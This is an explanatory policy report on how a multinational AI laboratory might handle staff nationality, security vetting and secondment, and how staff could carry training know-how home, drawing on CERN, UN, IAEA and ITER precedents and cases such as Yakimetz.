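# Staff nationality, secondment and security vetting in multinational AI labs

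## What a multinational AI lab would be and what its staff would know

A multinational AI lab is a laboratory that several governments jointly own, fund or oversee to develop advanced artificial intelligence. No such lab exists at the frontier of the field, where private companies build the strongest models. The handful of existing proposals borrow from older joint ventures such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites.

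The governments that sign the agreement setting up a multinational AI lab are its member states. The host state is the member where the lab, or one of its sites, is located. Staff could be international civil servants, who work for the lab itself and may take instructions only from it, or secondees, who are on loan from a home government or institute that expects them back. Either may have to go through vetting, an investigation of a person's history, finances, contacts and conduct. A security clearance is the formal decision, made after vetting, that the person may see secrets up to a stated level. A clearance may not be enough to see a particular secret, because a lab can also divide its secrets into compartments, each open only to named people who need it for their work.

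The European Union has come nearest to an official plan. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued in a submission to the European Commission that RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), a planned EU body, could provide the research hub of a joint lab. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

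### Three designs and their staff

Three designs are detailed enough for their treatment of staff to be worth examining. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", where AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) outlines a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. The Centre for Future Generations advocates a "CERN for AI". *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) sets out the principles, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) develops them into a blueprint.

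| | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | US and allied democracies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, with companies as partners | EU and associated European states, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada |
| Who decides | Members vote by equity; the US holds 52%, but major decisions need two thirds | The US government, after notifying or consulting the others | A board of member governments; a director runs daily business |
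| Who builds the models | One or more companies under contract | AI companies in partnership with governments | In-house teams for sensitive work, outside partners for much of the rest |
| Where | Data centres across the founding members, half of them in the US | The United States | One hub for staff, one to five sites for computing |

Forethought's design leaves hiring to a contractor such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the people who train the models would be company employees rather than secondees or international civil servants. The note calls for "very strong" information security. The draft treaty in its appendix calls more narrowly for security that prevents anyone from stealing the models, even with a state-level cyberattack, or realistically altering them into unsafe ones. Neither text covers whom the contractor may hire, who vets them or where they may work afterwards.

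The plan's most concrete safeguard is to encrypt the finished model, if the engineering allows it, and give part of it to each founding member. Two thirds of the founding members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. This is a sensible defence against the United States taking the model for itself, but it does not protect what engineers remember about how the model was trained.

Forethought's argument considers researchers only as bargaining power. Foreign researchers might hesitate to help build an AGI that Washington alone would control, so a joint project would give the US access to their talent. American researchers might also accept arduous security more willingly in a joint project. Allies could also threaten to ban their citizens from US-based AI projects. The author describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so the lack of any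 mention of clearances is probably an oversight. If the contractor were American, the company's own hiring rules and American law would presumably apply by default, and the other founding members would have signed up to a personnel policy they never negotiated.

Belfield says the US national security community would run the project's physical, cyber and personnel security. Researchers used to technology companies could face unfamiliar restrictions. Many government facilities require employees to be citizens, sometimes born in the country, and to have no close friends or family in adversary states who could be used to blackmail them. Vetting can cover finances, sexual preferences and drug use. Staff may need permission to attend scientific conferences abroad, and may work in sealed, windowless rooms without their own phones. Belfield expects the strictest versions of these rules to severely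 damage recruitment, retention and the speed of research. An American company could not impose all of them on its own, because US law forbids it to discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it to.

One of the paper's main reasons for including allies is their talent, especially from Britain and Canada, but a typical American citizenship requirement would exclude those same people. Belfield responds that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with NATO allies, and even more with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). This is good evidence that governments can trust one another with secrets, but weaker evidence that a laboratory could clear hundreds of foreign engineers fast enough to keep up with private competitors.

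Belfield also doubts the comparison with CERN. CERN could admit rival states because its physics had little military use, whereas advanced AI is a strategic asset and a target for spies. The Centre for Future Generations keeps the CERN name for its proposal but drops much of the openness. Juijn and colleagues budget for about 3,000 staff at an average cost of €500,000 a year each, all in one place because AI talent is too scarce to spread around. They divide the work into two security tiers. Research in the lower tier would be open to partners, including private companies. The upper tier would hold the most capable models and some defensive programmes. Its staff would face an insider-threat programme and occasional integrity tests, a standard taken from the scale of security levels developed by the think tank RAND. A government that wanted upper-tier research would have to meet strict cybersecurity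 requirements, and a country applying to join later might also have to satisfy conditions on the rule of law.

The 2025 blueprint organises the lab around those tiers. Upper-tier programmes would almost always use in-house teams at a central facility, often with a security liaison. Universities and firms elsewhere would do much of the lower-tier work, and their access would depend on their clearance and how far the lab trusted them. Companies that fund a programme could also contribute staff to it in return for part of the intellectual property, which amounts to secondment from the private sector.

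Petropoulos and colleagues oppose restricting hiring by nationality. They want a CERN for AI to be a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form that allows competitive pay and recruitment from outside Europe. They cite EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing undertaking, as a warning because it chose restrictive hiring conditions, including nationality requirements, and they write that a CERN for AI "cannot afford to do the same". EuroHPC did struggle to hire, adding only 21 people to reach a total of 36. But it blamed its small administrative staff and the rarity of the specialists it needed, so its experience is weak evidence against nationality rules.

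The blueprint's open hiring is in tension with its guarded upper tier. Only full members get upper-tier access, but this rule covers countries, companies and institutions, and does not settle what happens when the best candidate for an upper-tier team is a citizen of a partial member or a non-member. The blueprint also doesn't name an office that would grant the clearances. It says that more capable AI might one day force the lab into "wide security clearances, increased vetting or more centralisation", and recommends agreeing on the triggers for such changes in advance.

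### What staff could carry away

The simplest thing to steal is the model itself. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in a very large file, and anyone who copies that file has the model. A lab can keep the file on a few guarded servers and count the people who have access to it.

Training know-how, meaning the methods, design choices and practical skill that a team needs to train a frontier model, is harder to define than the model itself. Some of it is recorded in code, design documents, training settings and records of experiments, which an employee can copy onto a drive. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as which signs of trouble in a training run to ignore or which promising idea has already failed twice. Employees carry this knowledge in their heads, so a search at the gate will not find it.

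*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. The term covers ideas for training, such as the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. It also covers techniques applied afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it, and ways of running the finished model more cheaply. The definition excludes weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

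Such insights are hard to keep in one place because people need them to do their work. A single training recipe may sit in code on several developers' machines, in internal documents, in chat messages and in the memories of the team, and each copy is open to a different kind of theft. Engineers and operations staff often have to know a technique to apply it, so more people learn it as the project grows. Size makes a bespoke training system of tens of thousands of lines awkward to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop thought that the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

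The study drew on only twenty experts, so its ratings are informed opinion more than measurement. They judged that spying through people is highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill, and the study counts casual conversations and conference talks among the major risks. This is awkward for a multinational lab because a secondee may have been posted there partly so that they can discuss the work with colleagues at home, which would be a lapse for a company engineer.

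Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen insight can improve every later model that its new owner trains, provided they have their own chips, data and engineers. A member state with large data centres and an AI industry could therefore gain a great deal from one returning specialist, while a member without them might gain very little, even if both had paid the same subscription.

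### How much the know-how is worth

According to RAND's report, between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. The estimate, from research published in 2024, is imprecise. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the figure as 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude between sources.

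*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale of capability and difficulty, and uses it to estimate how quickly algorithms have improved. Its estimate is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that estimate as about sixfold a year, which would mean that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every four to five months.

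Suppose a lab's methods are two years ahead of a member's own national programme and, unrealistically, that one departing employee could carry all of them home. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, the programme could then match its old performance with an eighth of the computing power. At the sixfold rate it would need one thirty-sixth, and the interval that Tadepalli quotes gives a range from roughly a third to a fortieth. But those methods would be ordinary two years after the employee left if everyone else kept improving at that pace.

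The averages may also mislead about where the value lies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress to very few ideas. At the computing scales of 2023, replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer accounts for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. Most of the remainder comes from better balancing model size with the amount of training data. The gains also depend heavily on scale. The 2024 research implied a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but the figure could be as low as twentyfold for small training runs.

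If the future resembles that past, most of what a lab's staff know will be worth little to an outsider, but one or two ideas, simple enough to explain in a conversation, will be worth an enormous amount. The members with the biggest computers would gain the most. But both of the large ideas in that history came out in published papers, so the record is better evidence of how much an idea can be worth than of how long a lab could keep one secret.

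### Why members would join and what they would fear

Governments would pay for such a lab to gain expertise as well as access to its models. A member that gained no expertise would be paying to train other countries' engineers. Petropoulos and colleagues list among the benefits of membership that scientists and engineers "bring techniques back to their home institutions", and they cite the original CERN as proof that this works. The Science|Business piece also argues that CERN brings talented people together from all over Europe for a time and then sends them home with what they have learned.

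The same blueprint lists "unauthorized technology transfer" among the breaches that could get a member expelled. Belfield reports a similar worry in Washington that bringing in allies gives adversaries more chances to steal technical insights. Under Forethought's plan, members would agree not to train models above a set amount of computing without the project's permission, which would narrow the lawful uses of know-how at home. That might ease some of the fear, but it would also rule out much of what a member could hope to do with its returning engineers, and it would make them most valuable to a government considering breaking the agreement.

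One way to draw the line would be to use the Centre for Future Generations' two tiers, letting staff take lower-tier techniques out of the lab but not upper-tier ones. This would be hard to apply to an engineer who had spent three years moving between the tiers, because she might not know in which one she learned a given technique. Her government, which paid for those three years, would also have little incentive to find out.

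## How nationality decides who can be hired

A government can get a trained engineer back only if the lab hires its citizens. Nationality rules therefore determine which member governments could receive the lab's know-how.

The least restrictive policy is to ignore nationality, which is close to what Petropoulos and colleagues recommend for a CERN for AI. CERN itself hires almost entirely from its member states, while the United Nations sets a target range of posts for each country. Governments sometimes treat senior posts as theirs to fill. By convention, an American heads the World Bank and a European heads the International Monetary Fund. An organisation can also exclude particular nationalities. In January 2026, for example, US senators called for a ban on Chinese citizens at the American national laboratories.

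A lab could combine several of these policies. Reserving senior posts might have the largest effect on know-how, because the person who runs model training sees the work of many teams, while even a hundred compatriots in accounts and building maintenance would learn very little about training. CERN's member states instead make senior appointments collectively through its Council. Under CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007), as updated in 2016, the Council appoints the Director-General and, on the Director-General's recommendation, the directorate and the heads of department.

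### CERN's members-only rule

CERN's *Eligibility Criteria* restrict most jobs to nationals of its member and associate member states. CERN's *Member States* currently lists 25 full members and 11 associates. A few programmes, such as summer studentships, are open more widely, and one theoretical physics fellowship is only for people from outside the membership. For other staff posts, CERN's *Recruitment Policy* allows CERN to hire an outsider only in exceptional circumstances, when the member states' labour market lacks a specialised skill and the Director-General agrees. A minority of physics posts are exempt from this rule.

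Nationals of associate members face a further limit, which is purely financial and unrelated to security. CERN may award them appointments and contracts only up to an annual total that matches their country's contribution. Pakistan, Lithuania, Cyprus, Latvia and Croatia have reached that limit, so CERN currently turns away applicants from these countries.

An AI lab would reach such a ceiling quickly. Juijn and colleagues budget an average of €500,000 a year per employee. At that cost, an associate paying €10 million a year could have at most twenty of its citizens on the staff.

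These rules cover a minority of the people who work with CERN. The table combines the nationality rules with end-of-year numbers from CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

| Category | Number, end of 2025 | Role of nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,575 (full-time equivalents) | Members and associates only, with rare exceptions |
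| Fellows and graduates | 1,235 | Mostly the same, with some fellowships open to others |
| Students, trainees and apprentices | 516, plus 331 summer students during the year | Mostly the same, with summer studentships open to others |
| Scientific and project associates | 144 | Depends on the programme; a home institute normally employs them |
| Users (visiting researchers) | 12,639 | No balance between nationalities required; access comes through a home institute |

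CERN's users outnumber its staff, fellows and graduates by more than three to one. They come to run experiments under an agreement between CERN and the institute that employs them, and the rule on fair distribution of nationalities does not apply to them. At the end of 2024, CERN (2025) counted 2,101 users from institutes in the United States, which is not a member state. Italy, the member state with the most users, had 1,657.

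CERN's reputation for openness comes mostly from its users, the outside researchers who work on its experiments. An American physicist can easily work on a CERN experiment but would struggle to get a permanent job there. People who propose a CERN for AI should say whether they mean to copy its user access or its staffing rules, because an AI lab with thousands of outside users would be much harder to guard than one with a few foreign employees.

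### How CERN handles under-represented members

Under the Staff Rules, the Director-General must "strive to ensure as fair a distribution as possible" of staff among member-state nationalities, but competence and integrity come first. For years this approach left some countries with far fewer staff than they thought they were paying for, and they complained.

In *Conscious hiring at CERN*, a presentation to one of the laboratory's departments, Purvis (2024) quotes a warning from Fabiola Gianotti, then Director-General, that several poorly represented member states had openly said their support for CERN's future might depend on it hiring more of their nationals. This included support for the Future Circular Collider, CERN's proposed next big machine. The slides list Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Norway and Sweden as under-represented. The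 over-represented group includes CERN's two host countries, France and Switzerland, as well as Italy, Belgium, Greece, Poland, Portugal and Bulgaria.

CERN responded in 2024 with measures that it insists are not quotas. According to Bello's *Strengthening our diverse workforce while upholding excellence*, candidates from over-represented countries may fill no more than half of the interview places for a staff post, and hiring one of them into certain professional grades needs the Director-General's approval. CERN also stopped requiring recruits to arrive proficient in both English and French, and it exempted jobs that need local knowledge.

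In practice, a limit on interviews combined with a final veto is fairly close to a quota, even if a manager can still appoint the best candidate. Purvis lists slower recruitment, the loss of good candidates and tokenism among the risks. CERN can probably accept these risks because so many people want to work there. In 2025 it advertised 213 staff vacancies and drew 21,255 applicants, about a hundred for each. A lab competing with AI companies for a few hundred specialists would be much less able to turn candidates down.

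### Why CERN can do without clearances

CERN's founding Convention rules out work for military requirements and obliges the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available, which removes most of the reason for vetting. Before starting work, recruits supply medical examination results and proof of family status, nationality and qualifications, and the Director-General may ask for references. The recruitment rules do not require a security investigation. Employees need written permission for public statements about the organisation, but not for communications directly related to its science.

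CERN publishes its results, so a spy there would mostly learn things a few months before everyone else. When a physicist goes home with new skills, her government has got what it paid for and the other member states have lost nothing. Members therefore have little reason to care about staff nationality, except to make sure each country gets a fair share of the jobs.

An AI lab could run its lower tier in much the same way if it published that tier's research, but this would not work for the upper tier that Juijn and colleagues describe. Hiring only citizens of member states for the upper tier would be a poor substitute for vetting, since it would admit untrustworthy citizens and reject trustworthy outsiders.

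### What happened to Russian scientists

CERN ended its cooperation with Belarusian institutions in June 2024 and with Russian ones on 30 November 2024, in response to the invasion of Ukraine. It applied the cutoff by institute and said that relations would continue with Russian and Belarusian scientists affiliated elsewhere. A Russian physicist at an Italian university, for example, could continue working with CERN. The Council resolution quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* makes the same distinction between affiliation and nationality.

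Swissinfo's *CERN to expel 500 Russian scientists from November 30* reported that 500 scientists were affected, around 100 of whom had already joined institutes outside Russia. blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reported that fewer than 350 scientists still had a Russian affiliation just before the deadline.

Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* describes how CERN handled the break. The laboratory gave priority to scientists who had signed statements against the Russian government and would have been in danger at home, and to people essential to running the accelerator or the experiments. About 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. Those who returned to Russian institutes would remain on their collaborations' publications for a year. Roughly 100 PhD students who had to leave kept access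 to CERN data for a year to finish their theses.

CERN's break with Russia left at least one gap, the nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is legally an international organisation, and a source told The Insider that this was apparently why CERN had left it a "loophole".

An affiliation test is fairer than a nationality test, but it relies on everyone having an employer elsewhere. If an AI lab employed its engineers directly and a member state then left or was expelled, the lab would have no outside institute to cut ties with. It would have to dismiss people for their citizenship or keep them on while their government became a rival. It could not reasonably offer those who left a year's access to its training data. The founding agreement should settle this in advance, because the lab is unlikely to settle it well during a diplomatic crisis.

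### The UN's formula, worked for an AI lab

The UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main consideration in hiring, with due regard for recruiting as widely as possible across the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar rule. For a limited set of professional posts, the UN Secretariat applies the geographic part of the rule by setting a "desirable range" for the number of nationals from each country. The ranges use weights the General Assembly set in 1987, with 40% of the posts divided equally among the members, 5% by population and 55% by contributions to the budget.

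For a country with a share *p* of the members' combined population and a share *c* of the budget, in an organisation with *N* posts and *M* members, the middle of the range is:

*N* × (0.40/*M* + 0.05*p* + 0.55*c*)

The range runs 15% above and below that figure. Small countries get a little extra room, because the range must extend at least 4.8 posts each way and its upper limit can't be lower than 14 posts.

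Suppose a lab has 1,000 posts and ten member countries. One member pays 52% of the budget, the same as the American share of Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, and has 40% of the combined population. The other nine have equal populations and pay equal amounts.

| Posts | Largest payer | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| From membership | 40 | 40 |
| From population | 20 | 3 |
| From contribution | 286 | 29 |
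| Middle of the range | 346 | 73 |
| Desirable range | 294 to 398 | 62 to 84 |

The largest payer would supply just over half the money and about a third of the staff. It would get 520 posts if they were allocated by contributions alone, and 100 if every member got an equal share. The assumption about population hardly matters, since the largest payer would get 326 posts if it had none of the members' combined population and 376 if it had all of it.

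The formula was written for an organisation with far more members. The equal share gives each country about 0.2% of the posts when there are 193 members, but 4% when there are ten. A member that paid 1% of this lab's budget and had 1% of the population would have a midpoint of 46 people. A small country that wants to train its engineers would benefit greatly from this, and the largest payer would probably object for that reason.

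The UN treats these ranges as targets, so it can still appoint a candidate from a country outside its range. The formula counts staff regardless of what each person learns. A lab that cared about the spread of know-how would do better to set separate ranges for the teams that train models, where a member's share could easily differ greatly from its share of the whole staff.

### How much of the talent pool each rule would remove

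The usual source on where AI researchers come from is the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a US think tank. It classifies researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by the country of their first degree. The figures in circulation differ. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that nearly half of top-tier researchers, roughly the top fifth, come from China. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives 38%, which it attributes to the 2024 conference and similar ones.

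The two articles may be describing different groups. In the tracker's 2022 edition, 47% of the top fifth of AI researchers worldwide had a first degree from China, as did 38% of those working at American institutions. American institutions employed 42% of the top fifth and Chinese ones 28%. These numbers are four years old, and China's share has probably risen since.

Among the smaller group of elite researchers, about 72% have first degrees from outside the United States and about a third come from India or China, according to *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025). In MacroPolo's data, China alone accounts for roughly a quarter. Kraus's figures leave about 28% with American first degrees and about 39% from all other countries, which is enough to estimate the effects of different hiring rules.

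| Hiring rule | Share of elite researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Anyone except Chinese nationals | About a quarter |
| Nationals of Forethought's nine founding members | Between a third and 72% |
| Nationals of the members of a CERN for AI | At least 60% |
| US citizens only | About 72% |

The CERN for AI does badly because its proposed membership leaves out the United States, China and India. This supports Petropoulos and colleagues' case for recruiting from outside Europe.

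All of these estimates probably overstate how many people a rule based on current citizenship would exclude. Someone who studied in Beijing, took a doctorate in California and became an American citizen counts as Chinese in the data, but such a rule would let her in. China does not recognise dual nationality, so she would normally have lost her Chinese citizenship. A rule based on place of birth, which Belfield says some American facilities apply, would keep her out.

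Conference papers are also an imperfect guide to the people a lab would want to hire. The best engineers at AI companies may publish little, and many of the Chinese researchers in the count work in China and would not apply. For a lab that recruited mainly in the United States, the 38% figure is more useful than the 47%.

Foreign AI researchers are common in the United States. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of the country's leading AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Kraus adds that six of the eight people who introduced the transformer came from outside the country.

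### Whether to exclude Chinese nationals

The case for excluding Chinese nationals starts with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Officials could also put pressure on an engineer who has no wish to spy through their parents in China. Other governments can also compel their citizens or companies to help them, but the members of an allied lab would worry less about one another than about China.

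The Chinese government already seems to regard its researchers' knowledge as something to guard, so it has presumably also considered what they might learn abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported in March that staff at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek faced travel restrictions and that some had handed over their passports.

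A ban would also be simple to run. AI Frontiers notes that a standard US government background check can take months or years, and suggests that checks might be impossible to complete for many of the people an AI project would want, because so many come from China. If so, a lab with strict clearances but no formal ban could still exclude most Chinese applicants after a long wait.

Kraus replies that only a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets, and that companies can deter them with better cybersecurity and vetting. He also argues that China is so close behind that it has little to gain from copying American methods. That last argument is weak for a multinational lab, because a good lab will have methods worth copying.

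A Just Security article proposes that labs screen people by their conduct and contacts instead of their nationality. One provision of the US arms-export rules already works this way, allowing some foreign employees access after screening for things like regular travel to certain countries or business ties there. The article recommends reserving the closest scrutiny for the few people who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards. This is a sensible way to protect the model, but it does less to protect knowledge of how to train one.

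The main objection to a ban is that it would push talented people towards rivals. Just Security notes that China recruits researchers through state programmes such as Qiming, and warns that policies hostile to foreigners would help China. This concern has some basis, since a June 2026 US order briefly led Anthropic to cut off its own foreign staff from two of its models. But most of the evidence concerns immigration. Kraus cites a survey of international students who planned to take a PhD and stay in the United States. Of these students, 18% said they would definitely not have come if student visas had a fixed time limit, and another 31% said they probably would not have. Their answers are weak evidence of what an experienced engineer would do after one lab turned her down.

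A Chinese researcher barred from one lab might well go to another AI company in the same country. Chinese researchers who settle in the United States tend to stay. In a 2025 study, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions. A lab that banned Chinese researchers would therefore lose good people without necessarily sending many of them to China.

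Forethought's plan would limit training outside the project, so a researcher whom the project refused to hire might find no other employer in the member states doing frontier work. China would then be the obvious place to continue her career. A ban on Chinese nationals would therefore help Chinese recruiters most when the lab has a near-monopoly among its members, which is also when it has the most to protect from Chinese intelligence.

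## Seconded national staff and independent international civil servants

Two engineers of the same nationality can work at the same lab and have very different ties to their government. One resigned from her old job to join the lab, while the other is on a three-year loan from a ministry that is keeping his post open and will decide on his next promotion. If someone at the ministry asks them both what they have been working on, the seconded engineer has much more reason to answer.

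CERN employs its own staff, while institutes elsewhere employ most of its visiting researchers. An AI lab would probably need both groups too, and the terms on which it borrowed people would affect its independence and what its members learned from it.

### Five kinds of employment

An organisation can employ people itself, permanently or for a fixed term. It can borrow them from governments, either on its own contract or with the home employer still paying them. It can also hire a company that brings its own staff, as Forethought proposes.

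| | Who pays | Who instructs | Who promotes and disciplines | Who can recall the person | Where the person usually goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | Nobody | Retirement |
| Fixed-term official | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | Nobody, though the contract runs out | A company, institute or other organisation in any country |
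| Secondee on the organisation's contract | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation during the loan, the home employer afterwards | The home government, mainly by refusing an extension | Back to the home employer |
| Secondee on the home payroll | The home employer | The organisation, day to day | Mostly the home employer, though the organisation can send the person back | The home employer | Back to the home employer |
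| Employee of a contracted company | The company | The company, within its contract with the organisation | The company | The company | Another project, or a rival company |

According to the United Nations' *secondment from government service*, the UN appoints government secondees on its own contracts, pays them and applies its rules to them, but they keep the right to return to their government, along with promotion and pension rights there. The UN should get the agreement of the country's diplomatic mission before the secondment begins and before any extension. A government can therefore limit how long its secondee stays, even though the UN pays the salary.

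Staff seconded to the European Union often stay on their home employer's payroll. The European External Action Service (2014), the EU's diplomatic service, has separate rules for these "seconded national experts", who come from member states' public administrations. A CERN for AI with an EU legal form could easily take staff on secondment in the same way.

Promotion may be the strongest tie in the table. A secondee can follow the lab's instructions in good faith and still know that a ministry will judge whether the three years were useful. Company engineers have a similar tie to their employer, and a contractor that also sells its own AI models would have an obvious use for what its engineers learned.

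### The rule against taking instructions

The usual rule on staff independence comes from *Chapter XV* of the UN Charter. Under Article 100, staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states undertake not to try to influence them. Article 101 gives the Secretary-General the power to appoint staff under General Assembly regulations. Governments can recommend candidates but have no right to appoint them.

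Article VII of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, contains much the same ban on instructions. It also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. This is closer to what an AI lab would need, because IAEA inspectors see commercially valuable plants that belong to the agency's members.

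The IAEA's staff regulations turn these principles into personal duties. In an early version, the IAEA put all of a staff member's working time at the disposal of its Director General and repeated the ban on instructions. In the 1959 text, it required every staff member to swear or promise to act "with the interests of the Agency only in view". The Director General makes this declaration publicly, at a meeting of the member states.

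The UN's staff regulations still require staff to make a nearly identical promise. In Inter Press Service's *UN Staff Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General* (2026), Samir Sanbar, who once ran the UN's public information department, said he was unsure whether the UN still required it, since several former government officials had joined the Secretariat.

A duty of confidentiality normally outlasts the job. ITCILO's *Staff Regulations* (2011), which cover the International Labour Organization's training centre in Turin, forbid officials to pass on unpublished information they know through their position, even after they leave. The IAEA places a similar duty on its staff. An AI lab could apply such a duty to a document or a training recipe without much difficulty, but applying it to tacit knowledge would be far harder, since a former employee can't stop using her judgement about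 which experiments are worth running.

The IAEA's policy on length of service makes this more important. Its Statute requires it to keep permanent staff to a minimum, and most of its professionals start on a contract of about three years and leave after about seven. Other organisations have similar policies. The Union for the Mediterranean (2018), an intergovernmental body in Barcelona, limits most of its staff to six years in total, with no expectation of renewal.

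This kind of rotation brings in people with recent technical experience and gives more countries a turn, but departing staff also take a lot of knowledge with them. If an AI lab had 1,000 staff who each stayed seven years, about 140 would leave every year, compared with 40 if they each stayed 25 years. All of them could leave with that knowledge without having broken their promise of independence, because the promise only covers whose orders they follow at work.

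### Borrowed experts at the IAEA and ITER

The IAEA also uses "cost-free experts", specialists paid for by a member government. Many work on safeguards, the checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency gets skills that its regular budget might not cover, and the government gets some influence over which work goes ahead by choosing which posts to fund.

In the 1990s, some governments lent the UN so many staff free of charge that other members objected. Wealthy countries could afford to lend military officers and specialists, who filled jobs that people from poorer countries had no chance of getting. In 1997 the General Assembly restricted the practice to very specialised skills that the UN lacked and to temporary help with urgent new tasks. A multinational AI lab would face a stronger version of this complaint, because few governments could find a spare frontier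 engineer to lend, and those that could would already have the strongest AI industries. The members with the most to learn would pay subscriptions without getting the interesting jobs.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, mixes seconded and directly employed staff more deliberately. Its members are China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The 2006 ITER Agreement provides for both direct employees and staff seconded by the members, and bans all of them from taking outside instructions. Direct employees, usually on fixed-term contracts of up to five years, do most of the work. ITER also hosts "project associates", whose home institutes continue to employ them.

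ITER's members can count secondees as part of their contribution, alongside the magnets and other components they build. Suppose an AI lab did this and valued each secondee at €500,000 a year, the average staff cost in Juijn and colleagues' budget. A member could then send 30 engineers instead of €15 million a year in cash. This would suit a country with good universities and a tight budget. But it would give every member a reason to send whoever it could most easily spare, so the lab would need the right to refuse people.

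### How governments keep hold of their staff

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, joined the UN's Russian translation service in 1977 on the recommendation of the Soviet mission. By 1982 he was a programme officer with good reviews, and his latest contract, for one year, described him as on secondment from his government. According to the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333* (1987), there was evidence that the Soviet authorities were planning to replace him with someone they had already chosen and wanted him to train. They suggested that he do this in Moscow, but the UN refused him leave.

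On 8 February 1983 Yakimetz's head of office told him he wanted to extend the contract. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the day after that he resigned from his Soviet posts. The UN put him on leave with full pay and barred him from its buildings, though it promoted him in June. In November it told him his contract would end. His head of office, whom nobody had consulted, called this "extraordinary". A senior aide to the Secretary-General told the New York Times that an extension needed Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused".

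Yakimetz took the UN to its Administrative Tribunal, which then heard staff disputes. He relied on a General Assembly resolution that promised staff with five years of good service "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. The tribunal rejected his case in 1984. According to the United Nations (1987) summary, it held that renewing a secondment required the government's consent. The Secretary-General could have offered Yakimetz a career post but did not have to, and the tribunal accepted the Secretary-General's word that he had considered the matter, without asking when or how.

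The International Court of Justice reviewed that decision in 1987 and found, by 11 votes to 3, that the tribunal had not misinterpreted the Charter. This endorsement was limited because the Court checked only for legal errors and did not retry the case. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* says the central question was whether Yakimetz had received reasonable consideration at all. The Court also saw no evidence that the Soviet Union had put improper pressure on the UN, and said the tribunal could not have ruled on such pressure even if it had occurred. The Charter's promise that governments will not interfere with staff therefore did little to protect Yakimetz.

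Three Chinese colleagues, Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, did better. They took verbatim records of UN meetings under five-year contracts that described them as on secondment from the Chinese government. In 1989 their department recommended them for career-track posts. According to the United Nations Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482*, the UN instead asked China to extend their secondments by two years. China agreed to extend them only until the end of December and promised to recommend successors.

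The three said that China, which was content for three others from the same intake to stay, had singled them out because they refused its repeated demands for their salaries. Two of them had also protested against China's treatment of the student demonstrations in Beijing, and all three were afraid to go home. They resigned from any government posts they might hold, but the UN still let their contracts lapse in January 1990. The UN argued that Chinese delegates needed to trust the people recording their speeches, that political quarrels could disrupt the team, and that career posts would upset the rotation of staff with Beijing.

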